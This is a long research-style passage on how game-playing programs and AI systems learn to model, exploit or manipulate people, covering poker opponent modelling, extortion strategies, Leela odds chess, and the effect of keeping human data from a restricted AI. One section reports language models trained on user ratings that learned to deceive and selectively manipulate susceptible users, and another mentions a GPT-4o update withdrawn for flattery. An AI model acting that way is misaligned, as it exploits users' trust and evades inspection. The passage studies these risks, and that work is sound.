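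To see how the benefit changed with the amount of data, Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. With 1% of the training data, about 100 problems and 1,900 judgments, the network that had first learned from BEAST had a squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for one trained only on the human judgments. These correspond to typical misses of about 13 and 20 percentage points in the share of people choosing a gamble. The gap fell to 0.0009 with a quarter of the data, and with all of it the two networks were practically equal, at about 0.0095.

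On an older benchmark with fewer than 100 training problems, a network that learned only from the raw data had an error of 0.074. BEAST alone had 0.0099, and the network that combined the two had 0.0053.

BEAST is a human model by the definition used here, although it has few parts. Its short account of how people misjudge risk took the place of many thousands of recorded choices. Engineers who keep human data from a restricted AI by limiting the number of records could miss this kind of leak, because a few pages of a psychology textbook might teach the AI more about people than a large file of games.

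### A small leak of game records

If a few thousand human games slipped into the training data of a system that otherwise learned by self-play, they would add little to its ability to win two-player zero-sum games. They would improve its predictions of human play, as the 1,858 Hanabi games did. Their value for coordination would depend on the game. In Overcooked, about eight games per kitchen helped Carroll and colleagues' agent in most kitchens, but agents trained on the small Hanabi sample were still worse partners than an agent trained without human data.

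One reason for the difference is how often a situation recurs. In the earlier example, people chose B 20% of the time. An estimate from 16 observations would often be off by 10 percentage points. If the anchor probability were 10% or 30% instead of 20%, piKL with λ = 1 would choose B 23% or 54% of the time instead of 40%. Two cooks in a small kitchen face much the same situations repeatedly. A card game rarely repeats a position, so a program must generalize from similar positions, which it can do well only with many examples or a good prior idea of how people think.

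The same applies to leaked data about one person. Twenty games were enough only for a model that had already learned from a large population, and a restricted AI would lack that earlier training. It might use a varied set of self-play agents in place of Tang and colleagues' prototypes, but none of these experiments tested that.

These studies also leave out the most direct test of how much human data is enough. Researchers would start with one strong self-play agent, add human games in steps from none to many thousands, and test each version with real people on winning, prediction, exploitation and coordination separately. The Hanabi challenge comes closest, with three amounts of data, but its partners were programs and it did not measure exploitation. None of these studies tested whether records from one game help a system predict or influence people in anything else. Whether they do may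 matter more than how many games leak for the manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about.

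## Poker programs that learn an opponent's weaknesses

A program that starts with no information about people can still learn about the person it is playing. Much of the research on this uses poker, where the amount won matters and a player who never loses may still earn less than one who exploits an opponent's bad habits. The algorithms estimate the opponent's policy from the hands played so far, then choose a reply that profits if the estimate is right without losing too much if it is wrong.

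### Counting actions

Loki, a 1990s program from the University of Alberta, learned its opponents' habits by counting their actions in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. *Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) explains that Loki sorted each opponent's actions into 36 categories, according to the betting round, the cost of staying in, and whether the player folded, called or raised. Loki used the frequencies to estimate how strong a hand that opponent needed for each action.

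Loki used the estimate to weight the 1,081 pairs of cards that an opponent could hold after the first three shared cards. In one example, a queen and a ten of spades start with a weight of 0.90 because players usually keep them. The shared cards don't help this hand, so when the opponent bets, the weight falls to 0.01, because players normally need a better hand to bet. Loki never lowered a weight to zero in one step, so no hand became impossible. Papp (1998) writes that Loki blended the counts with built-in defaults until it had 20 observations of a situation.

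Billings and colleagues tested several versions of Loki in simulated ten-player games of 100,000 hands. One version assumed that everybody played as Loki did, and another learned each opponent's frequencies. Both beat the versions without these models, and the one that learned individual habits did best. When one copy of it played nine copies of the basic program at stakes of $2 and $4, it won about $5,000 in 100,000 hands, or about 25 thousandths of a $2 small bet (mb) per hand. They did not measure how much an opponent could have won by distorting the learned frequencies, though they note that strong players mislead each other in this way. For example, a player may act conservatively early in a session and exploit that image later.

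### Twenty revealed bets

The betting game from the discussion of game theory shows how much a program can learn from counting bluffs. A third of an equilibrium bettor's bets are bluffs, compared with one in eleven for the cautious person. Suppose a caller sees the cards behind 20 bets and stops calling if two or fewer were bluffs. The caller will correctly identify the cautious person about 73% of the time, and will mistake the equilibrium bettor for a cautious one about 2% of the time.

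The cautious person bets in 55% of hands, so a caller who calls half of those bets needs about 73 hands to see 20 of them. In a match of 200 hands, that leaves 127 in which folding earns an extra 0.2 coins each. If the caller reaches the right conclusion, the gain is about 25 coins on top of the 50 that equilibrium play would earn.

Bayesian inference can do the same job without a fixed cutoff. The program starts with a set of possible opponent policies and a probability for each. After each observation, it raises the probability of the policies that made the observation likely. If the two bettors start out equally likely, 20 revealed bets with two bluffs make the cautious one about 20 times as likely as the other. Four bluffs in 20 bets would leave them almost equally likely.

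Southey, Bowling and colleagues applied this to hold'em in *Bayes' Bluff* (2012, first presented in 2005). Their program draws 1,000 possible opponent policies from its starting assumptions and reweights them as play goes on. When a hand ends in a fold and the opponent's cards stay hidden, the program adds up the probability of the observed bets over every hand the opponent might have held. In the betting game, the equilibrium bettor bets with probability 0.75 and the cautious one with probability 0.55, so a bet that the caller folds to counts slightly against the cautious one. The program then plays a best response to the whole weighted set, to the most likely policy, or to one policy drawn at random according to the weights.

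Southey and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds. In matches of 200 hands, it won more than a frequency-counting program. With two of the three kinds of response, the winning rate settled within ten hands. But the opponents were drawn from the distribution the program assumed at the start, which they call the best possible case for it. They also played it against an exact equilibrium program, which nobody can beat on average. The weights then settled on a single policy in fewer than 20 hands, although the starting assumptions suited this opponent poorly. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) warn against relying on any single estimate, since the opponent's real policy is very unlikely to match it exactly.

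### Hidden cards and unfamiliar situations

Learning an opponent's weaknesses takes far more hands in real poker than in the betting game. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, studied nearly the easiest case, Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck and in which two numbers describe everything the program needs to know about its opponent. Even so, the better of their two learning methods needed about 200 hands to come close to the highest possible winnings against a typical opponent, and several hundred against others. Hoehn and colleagues note that matches with people last at most a few hundred hands.

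The program can make a smaller gain sooner. In matches of different lengths up to 400 hands, it did close to its best overall when it explored for 50 hands and then exploited what it had learned. Hoehn and colleagues also found that some equilibrium policies reveal an opponent's habits faster than others, so a player can learn faster without giving up the equilibrium guarantee.

Folding slows learning because it hides the opponent's cards. The counting program that Southey and colleagues used for comparison sometimes estimated that its opponent always had a winning hand. It then folded nearly every time, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected the estimate. The caller in the betting game has a milder form of this problem after deciding to stop calling. If the cautious person starts bluffing, the caller sees more bets but can't see that they are bluffs. In full poker, a run of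 bets might also come from good cards or from a decision to bet medium hands more often.

Because situations in full hold'em almost never repeat, a program also needs assumptions about how a player's choices in one situation relate to choices in another. For Southey and colleagues' program, a poker expert supplied them as five numbers:

- how strong a hand the player needs to open the betting
- how strong a hand the player needs to raise
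- how often the player bluffs, compared with the theoretical ideal
- how often the player folds, compared with the same ideal
- how often the player disguises a strong hand by playing it slowly

With these assumptions, the Bayesian program did about as well as the counting program over 200 hands. The five numbers resemble a small human model, because they come from an expert's idea of how poker players differ. Southey and colleagues suggest records of human games as one source of better assumptions, but a restricted AI could use neither those records nor the expert's numbers.

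### Limiting the cost of a wrong estimate

A best response to an estimated policy can lose badly to anyone else. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) demonstrated this in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* with seven programs for two-player limit hold'em. They observed each program for typically 5 million hands, estimated its policy from the frequencies, and calculated a best response in a simplified version of the game. Each best response beat the program it was designed for, often by a large margin, but most lost to the other programs. One of the seven, A60, was a failed experiment that a good opponent could beat by more than 2,000 mb a hand, while folding every hand loses only 750. Yet A60 beat every best response designed for a different program.

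Johanson and colleagues' remedy, the restricted Nash response, is to solve a modified game in which the opponent follows the estimated policy with probability p and plays freely the rest of the time. The program then plays its side of the solution. At p = 0 that side is an equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the estimated policy.

In the betting game, always folding to a bet beat equilibrium play as long as the cautious person bet everything in fewer than four hands out of nine. A restricted Nash response to that person therefore calls half the bets if p is below 5/9 and always folds if p is above 5/9. Hold'em has a huge number of such decisions with different switching points, so the policy changes more gradually as p rises.

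Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same exploitability or less can win more from the estimated opponent than a restricted Nash response. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) had earlier proposed limiting the possible loss and looking for the most profitable policy within that limit. Johanson and colleagues point out that this required too much computation for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

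The table gives winnings in mb per hand against each program. Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each restricted Nash response had an exploitability of about 100 mb in the simplified game.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Best response to the estimate | Restricted Nash response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
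| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 |

The restricted Nash responses were exploitable by about 100 mb. They won six or seven times as much as the near-equilibrium program against the two weakest opponents, A60 and A80, and 14 to 49 mb more than it did against four of the sounder ones. The full best responses won even more from A60 and A80, but an ideal opponent could have beaten these responses by thousands of mb. Averaged over all the opponents, including the near-equilibrium program itself, the best responses scored between −148 and 3 mb, the restricted Nash responses between 43 and 78, and the near-equilibrium program 56.

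These results depend on a very large number of observed hands. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than about 100,000 hands, relying more on the estimate made the program easier to exploit and less profitable than equilibrium play. One cause was that the estimate defaulted to the opponent calling in any situation the program had never observed.

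Their method, data-biased response, sets p separately for each situation. Where the program has no observations, p is zero, so the program assumes the opponent could do anything. As observations accumulate, p rises toward a chosen maximum. In one version, it reaches half the maximum after one observation and nine-tenths after nine.

Johanson and Bowling tested data-biased responses on an overly aggressive program that a perfect counter-policy could have beaten by 28 mb in the simplified game. With a million observed hands, the responses won at most about 20 mb. With 100 or 1,000 hands, they gained very little over equilibrium play, but under most settings they became only slightly more exploitable. The method mostly prevents a program from acting on too little evidence. The program saw both players' cards after every observed hand, which does not happen at a real table.

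### Starting from an equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, designed an algorithm that starts without any record of its opponent and does not need to see folded cards. Its initial model of the opponent is an equilibrium strategy, which it updates as it observes the opponent's play. To estimate how often the opponent takes an action in a given situation, it adds five imaginary hands of equilibrium play to the real ones. If equilibrium play raises half the time and the opponent has raised in three hands out of ten, the estimate is (2.5 + 3)/15, or about 37%.

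The algorithm must then infer which hands the opponent raises with. It starts from the equilibrium policy and removes the weakest raising hands until the raising frequency matches the estimate. This assumes that the opponent plays sensibly apart from the observed difference. The program plays an equilibrium policy for the first 1,000 hands, then a best response to its estimate of the opponent, which it updates every 50 hands.

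Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the algorithm against three entrants from poker program competitions, chosen for their poor results because exploitation should help most against weak play. In matches of 3,000 hands, each replayed with the players' positions reversed to reduce the effect of luck, the algorithm beat them by 807, 1,156 and 1,054 mb a hand. An approximate equilibrium program beat the same three by 636, 665 and 552 mb a hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm did not measure how exploitable the algorithm is, and they warn that strong opponents might be able to exploit it significantly.

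One hand shows how the sensible-opponent assumption can fail. The algorithm was playing a program that always raises, and held a very weak hand on the last betting round. It had seen few replies to raises at that point, so its estimate still came mostly from equilibrium play, in which weak hands fold. It kept raising as a bluff and lost a large pot, because the program never folds. Its win rate against this program fell for several hundred hands before it rose.

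Ganzfried and Sandholm still believed that exploitation could never be safe when they designed this algorithm. A player who is $50 ahead can't safely risk that $50, because the lead may be luck against an opponent who plays an equilibrium. Their later work avoids this problem by counting gifts instead of winnings. Jeary and Turrini note that safe methods of this kind have worked in small games but do not scale to no-limit hold'em.

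More recent methods calculate the reply during the hand. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) observe that the search programs that beat human experts tend to win only slightly against weak opponents because they aim for equilibrium. Their method combines limited look-ahead with an opponent model, so a program can approximate a best response, or a more cautious reply, in games too large to solve in advance. This avoids much of the computation, but the program still needs enough hands to build the model. Ganzfried (2025) wrote that the effectiveness of opponent modeling in games of imperfect information was still "quite limited," and proposed an algorithm whose estimate converges to the opponent's true policy under certain assumptions.

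### Tests against people

Almost all of this evidence comes from matches between programs. The tests by Southey, Johanson, Ganzfried and their colleagues described above used no human opponents. Billings and colleagues, however, entered Loki in online games against people, for play money. It won consistently with and without the new opponent models, but because of luck and the changing mix of players, they could not conclude that the models helped. An earlier version of Loki started well online, but some opponents quickly noticed its patterns and changed their play to exploit them. In the best-known matches with professionals, Libratus mostly did not exploit its opponents and Pluribus did not adapt to them.

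Such tests need many hands because luck strongly affects the results. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at about 6,000 mb, so the average over 200 hands is uncertain by more than 400 mb. Detecting the 49 mb that a restricted Nash response gained against PsOpti4 would take nearly 60,000 hands against a person, unless the researchers corrected for luck. Most of the algorithms also assume that the opponent's policy stays fixed, which suits tests against programs but is often wrong for people.

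### Language models at the poker table

Large language models are trained on text that includes poker books and forum discussions, so they may start the first hand already knowing how people tend to play. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what an AI trained without human data could do.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, played eight language models against conventional poker programs. Every model lost to the equilibrium-seeking program in both Leduc and limit hold'em, though a few beat weaker programs that had learned by trial and error. The results don't establish the paper's conclusion that large models can exploit opponents who don't play an equilibrium, because each pairing lasted only 100 games and a fixed, fairly sound policy can also beat weak players. Dai and colleagues also found that the models misjudged their cards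 and sometimes acted against their own reasoning.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models at two-player no-limit hold'em against GTOWizard, a very strong program that aims for equilibrium play. With ordinary prompts, the models lost heavily. Li and colleagues then had a conventional program describe each position, pick the relevant advice from a library written by poker experts, and limit the model to reasonable actions. The table gives each model's results in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

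| Model | Ordinary prompt | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | −80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | −87 |

Both sides of this comparison depend on human knowledge, first in the training text and then in the library. The matches also don't test exploitation, because a program so close to equilibrium has few weaknesses for a model to find.

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, studied whether language models build opponent models. They had three copies of Claude play 100-hand sessions of hold'em against each other. In some sessions, the agents could keep written notes from one hand to the next. Agents with notes usually described their opponents with labels such as "aggressive" within the first seven hands. By about hand 15 they were predicting what a player would do in particular situations, and some later wrote about how an opponent saw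 them. Agents without notes produced no opponent models.

The agents also acted on their notes. One wrote that an opponent named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn," then bet a weak hand in three rounds until Doyle folded. Agents with notes and poker advice bluffed based on such a prediction in 18% of hands, compared with none for agents without notes.

There is much less evidence that the notes were accurate. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels against the opponents' behavior and found that 55% pointed in the right direction, which could easily be chance. Players who differed more from the rest of the table did tend to get stronger descriptions. The gap between the richest and poorest player was about twice as large when agents kept notes, but that difference was not statistically significant. Since all the players were copies of one model, there may also have been few real differences to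 find. A label written within seven hands is based on little evidence about the player, and probably reflects more of what the model has read about poker players in general.

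## Experiments in which machines learn to exploit people

Poker is a slow way to test whether a machine can exploit a person, because luck obscures small gains and players who fold don't show their cards. Researchers get clearer answers from simpler games with paid volunteers, and from chess games in which the machine starts with fewer pieces. The machines in these tests began with anything from no information about people to models trained on millions of human games.

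### Rock-paper-scissors

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the only policy that no opponent can exploit is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. People are bad at producing random sequences, as *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes, so a program can look for patterns in their moves. A simple tool is a Markov-chain predictor, which assumes that a person's next move depends only on their last few moves.

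Suppose a person has played rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, scissors, rock. A predictor with a memory of one move works like this:

- It counts what followed each move. Paper followed rock three times out of three, scissors followed paper three times out of four, and rock followed scissors three times out of four.
- The person's last move was rock, so it predicts paper.
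- It plays scissors, which beats paper, and adds the person's actual move to its counts.

A predictor with a memory of two moves searches for earlier cases of scissors followed by rock. It finds two, and paper came next both times.

In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) combined five predictors with memories of one to five moves. In each round, their program used the predictor that would have scored best over the last five rounds. It had no records of other players and began by choosing at random. A second version had ten predictors and looked back ten rounds.

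The researchers recruited 52 students at Zhejiang University, told them they were playing an AI, and had each play 300 rounds for money. The program beat more than 95% of them. On average it won about 36 more rounds than it lost. Luck alone typically produces a difference of around 14 in either direction. A student who broke even would have earned 50 yuan, and one who finished 36 rounds behind earned about 45. The program beat one student 198 rounds to 47, with 55 draws, and that student earned about 27 yuan.

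The students chose rock slightly too often, but always playing paper would have gained a program only about 10 rounds on average. Most of the program's lead therefore came from patterns in the order of the moves. The best memory length varied greatly between students, and memories of two to six moves did best overall. Wang, Huang and colleagues connect this with the limits of human short-term memory. A shortage of data could also explain it, since there are 81 possible sequences of four moves but 6,561 of eight, and few of the longer ones occur twice in 300 rounds.

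By the end of a match, the program's counts form a small model of its opponent. Keeping human records out of a restricted AI's training would not prevent this, because the program collects its data from the person it is playing. Designers would also have to limit how much the system can store about the people it deals with.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A machine can also calculate how to exploit people without observing anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one experiment, each received 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 50 cents and the other received nothing. Defecting always pays more in a single round, but players who meet repeatedly can reward each other's cooperation.

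In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. One such policy starts by defecting. It then cooperates with probability 9/13 (69%) after a round in which both players cooperated, and 7/13 (54%) after a round in which only the other player did. Otherwise it defects.

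To see what this achieves, let a be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, b the share in which only the program does, and c the share in which only the person does. The program cooperates in a + b of all rounds. Each time, it does so in response to one of the two outcomes above, so over a long game

a + b = (9/13)a + (7/13)c, which simplifies to 4a + 13b = 7c.

A player's surplus is the number of cents they earn above the 10 that mutual defection pays. The program's average surplus is 20a − 10b + 40c, and the person's is 20a + 40b − 10c. Three times the person's surplus minus the program's is 40a + 130b − 70c. This is ten times 4a + 13b − 7c, which is zero, so the program's average surplus is always three times the person's.

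A person who never cooperates with this program earns 10 cents a round, and one who always cooperates earns about 19. The person's best reply is full cooperation, which gives the program about 37 cents. This is why Press and Dyson's result became known as extortion.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students weren't told what kind of opponent they faced or how long the game would last. Two of the programs were extortionate, one strongly and one mildly. The other two were generous, meaning that they accepted the larger share of any shortfall below the 30 cents that full cooperation pays.

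The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the proof predicts, but less than the generous programs did. The strong and mild extortioners averaged 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, and the generous programs averaged 23.7 and 23.5. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners and in 68% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

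Against the strong extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues thought it unlikely that people simply had too little time to learn that cooperation paid, because people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

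The proof correctly predicted how the players would divide the surplus, but not how large it would be. Its size depended on people's dislike of unfair treatment, which also leads them to reject low offers in the ultimatum game. A program would not learn about this dislike from self-play between strangers, but if it could try both policies on enough people, it would still learn that generosity earns more.

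People sometimes give in to extortion because resisting would leave them worse off. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports games among people in which one member of a group had the power to replace another. The 13 powerful players who extorted others earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1. The 16 powerful players who did not extort others earned 22.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports games in which people could try extortion on each other. It worked only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and cooperation broke down in the others. A machine's chances of extorting people may therefore depend more on what happens to those who refuse than on how well it understands them.

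### An adversary trained on other people's choices

In a 2020 study, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network on records of human behavior to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence that network. The adversary could practice on this simulated person as often as it needed. It then faced new volunteers, while the network followed each volunteer's choices and updated its prediction of what they would do next.

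In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided when each would give a reward. It had to assign both options the same number of rewards, so it could influence people only through the timing. It still got them to choose its target option about 70% of the time. In another task, people had to respond to some symbols but not to others. By changing the order of the symbols, the adversary raised the number of errors by about a quarter.

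The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person decided how much money to entrust to the adversary, the amount tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal. Both were effective, so the same knowledge of human choices can serve either aim.

None of these tasks required the adversary to understand why people chose as they did. It did not have to learn each volunteer's habits from scratch, as the rock-paper-scissors program did, because the network had already learned what people generally do after a reward or a mistake.

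### Chess programs that start without a piece

In ordinary chess, the best engines beat every human by playing good moves, so their wins are weak evidence of exploitation. An engine that starts without its queen has a lost position and can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat strong club players at large handicaps.

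An ordinary chess engine assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, so when every line looks lost, it usually won't favor a confusing position over a simple one. Volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play, changed this assumption in three stages.

Leela Chess Zero's developers began with a setting called contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the user enters estimates of the players' strength, for example a rating of 2700 and an advantage of 250 points, and the engine adjusts its estimates of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The setting accounts for the opponent being weaker, but not for which mistakes people make. Results were poor with larger handicaps, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network seemed to "hallucinate"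 missing bishops back onto the board.

Next, the volunteers trained special networks for handicap games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on games in which Leela, missing a knight, played an engine that imitated strong human play. The human-like opponents used in training included Maia 1900, one of the Maia networks that predict human moves. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the networks used between 100,000 and 500,000 games each. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the training games, says the two sides never swapped colors. The network therefore learned handicap play for one color and human play for the other, which lets the engine look for moves that people are likely to miss.

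The third change was to the search. As an engine examines a position more deeply, it shifts the opponent's expected replies toward the best ones, so the imagined opponent keeps getting stronger. Joshi's method, search-contempt, fixes the mixture of expected replies after a set number of visits to a position. The engine then draws the opponent's replies from that mixture while it continues to improve its own moves.

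Joshi tested both kinds of search against a fixed opponent, with the engine playing without its queen:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain depth, more calculation made the ordinary engine play worse, because it chose moves to counter an opponent far stronger than the real one. Joshi reports that search-contempt also added about 150 rating points in online games against people.

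### Results against titled players

The next table gives Leela's results against strong players. All of the named opponents are grandmasters.

| Opponent | Missing piece | Speed | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Fast | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Fast | 6 | 7 | 1 |
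| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 minutes each, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Players in the world's top 50, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes each, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Titled players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 9 | 5 | 3 |

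Navara played a regular network that used contempt, while Liang, whose rating was almost the same, played a network trained for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits the new network with the improvement. The comparison involves only two people and 24 games, but the difference is large. This suggests that the engine learned something from practice against imitations of people that it could not get from a rating gap.

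Some of what Leela learned may have little to do with people. In the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman argues that a side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. A network could learn this from games against weakened copies of itself. These matches don't show how well such a network would do, so we can't tell from them how much of Leela's success depends on human games.

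Extra time helps the human. Kaufman reports in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 in fast games at knight odds, while Benjamin, a much lower-rated player, narrowly won his slow match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that playing slow games instead of fast ones is worth about 600 rating points to people facing Leela at rook odds, and about 500 in ordinary chess. Even in slow games, nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%.

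Leela is configured as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. It therefore often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and frequently lose. Leela's results in Jerusalem corresponded to a rating of 2417 against titled players but only 2321 against the whole field. A program that estimated each person's strength during the game might have won some of the games that weaker players drew.

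### Language models trained on user feedback

Language models are trained on human writing, so they start with far more information about people than any of these game programs. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained such models further to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users in situations resembling ordinary use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

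Training can favor manipulating only the users who seem susceptible. Suppose a manipulative answer earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while an ordinary answer earns 0. If 2% of users are susceptible, manipulating everyone earns −0.96 on average. But if some sign appears in the conversations of 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others, about 65% of the users who show it are susceptible. Manipulating only those who show the sign then earns more than giving everyone ordinary answers.

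Selective behavior is also hard to detect. An inspector who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Williams and Carroll tried further safety training and filtering out harmful answers with another model. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what the training rewards but not how often the rewarded behavior would work on real people. Some evidence from real use came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. The company later said a new training signal based on users' ratings may have contributed. The model flattered users in general, so the episode supports the concern about training on approval but not the finding about singling out susceptible users.

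### Contact with each person, and what people learn

These machines needed very different amounts of contact with the people they faced. The rock-paper-scissors program built its model of each student over 300 rounds. The extortion programs learned nothing during their 60 rounds, because the payoffs alone had determined their policies. Leela can beat a grandmaster in their first game, but only after hundreds of thousands of training games against programs that imitate people. Records of other people's play seem able to replace much of the contact with a particular person. However, none of these teams tested machines with and without human records on the same task. The chess matches of 2024 come closest to such a comparison.

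The students who played rock-paper-scissors knew that their opponent was a program, but most still lost. A player who suspects that an opponent is predicting their moves can protect themselves completely by rolling a die to choose each move, but they can't easily do so just by trying to be unpredictable.

In the prisoner's dilemma, people protected themselves against extortion without knowing what kind of opponent they faced. Hilbe and colleagues note that no single move reveals an extortioner, since the unfairness appears only over many rounds. People cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise, which was enough to limit the extortioner's earnings.

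Chess players can adapt, but it takes skill and a lot of practice. In a 2026 challenge, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14. He said that many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped. A lower-titled player who writes as ArnieChipmunk needed almost 100 attempts to beat Leela at rook odds.

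Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur, instead blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn. He drew 5 of his 14 games at rook odds this way and lost the other 9. His method exploited Leela's tendency to repeat moves, much as human experts have learned to exploit KataGo's blind spot.

Chess players know when they have lost and can study the game afterwards, but a person whom a language model has learned to flatter may not realize they are being exploited, and may give the answer a thumbs-up.

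## Hidden-role games and the reading of intentions

Players of hidden-role games such as Avalon and Werewolf know from the start that somebody at the table is lying to them, and most of the game is working out who. These games come closer than poker or chess to judging whether a stranger is loyal. A program can judge the players by what they do and say. Self-play can teach it a lot about their actions, but not what human talk means.

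### The rules

In five-player Avalon, cards secretly assign three players to the Resistance and two to the spies, who know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the spies are. Each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, each team member secretly votes for the mission to succeed or fail. Resistance members must vote for success, and a single spy can make the mission fail. The players learn the number of fail votes but not who cast them.

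The spies win after three failed missions, or if the players reject five proposals in a row. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless one of the spies, the Assassin, then correctly identifies Merlin. Merlin therefore has to steer the others without appearing to know too much.

In one seven-player version of Werewolf, also called Mafia, two players are Werewolves who know each other's role, and the others are a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. Each night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer finds out whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. By day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out. The Werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players, and the others win when both Werewolves are gone. Werewolf players depend more on talk than Avalon players, who get hard evidence about who is lying from the game's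 missions.

### DeepRole's table of beliefs

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that learned five-player Avalon by self-play without human data and plays without talking. The researchers used counterfactual regret minimization, which applies regret matching at each decision in a game. A player can face at least 10⁵⁶ situations in Avalon, so they split the game into 45 parts and worked backward from the last. They solved 120,000 random situations from that part, trained a neural network on the solutions to estimate each player's prospects, and used the network to solve the part before it. During a game, DeepRole recalculates its strategy from the current position and relies on the networks for everything further ahead. With more than two players, this method may not reach an equilibrium, so only testing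 could show whether the strategy was good.

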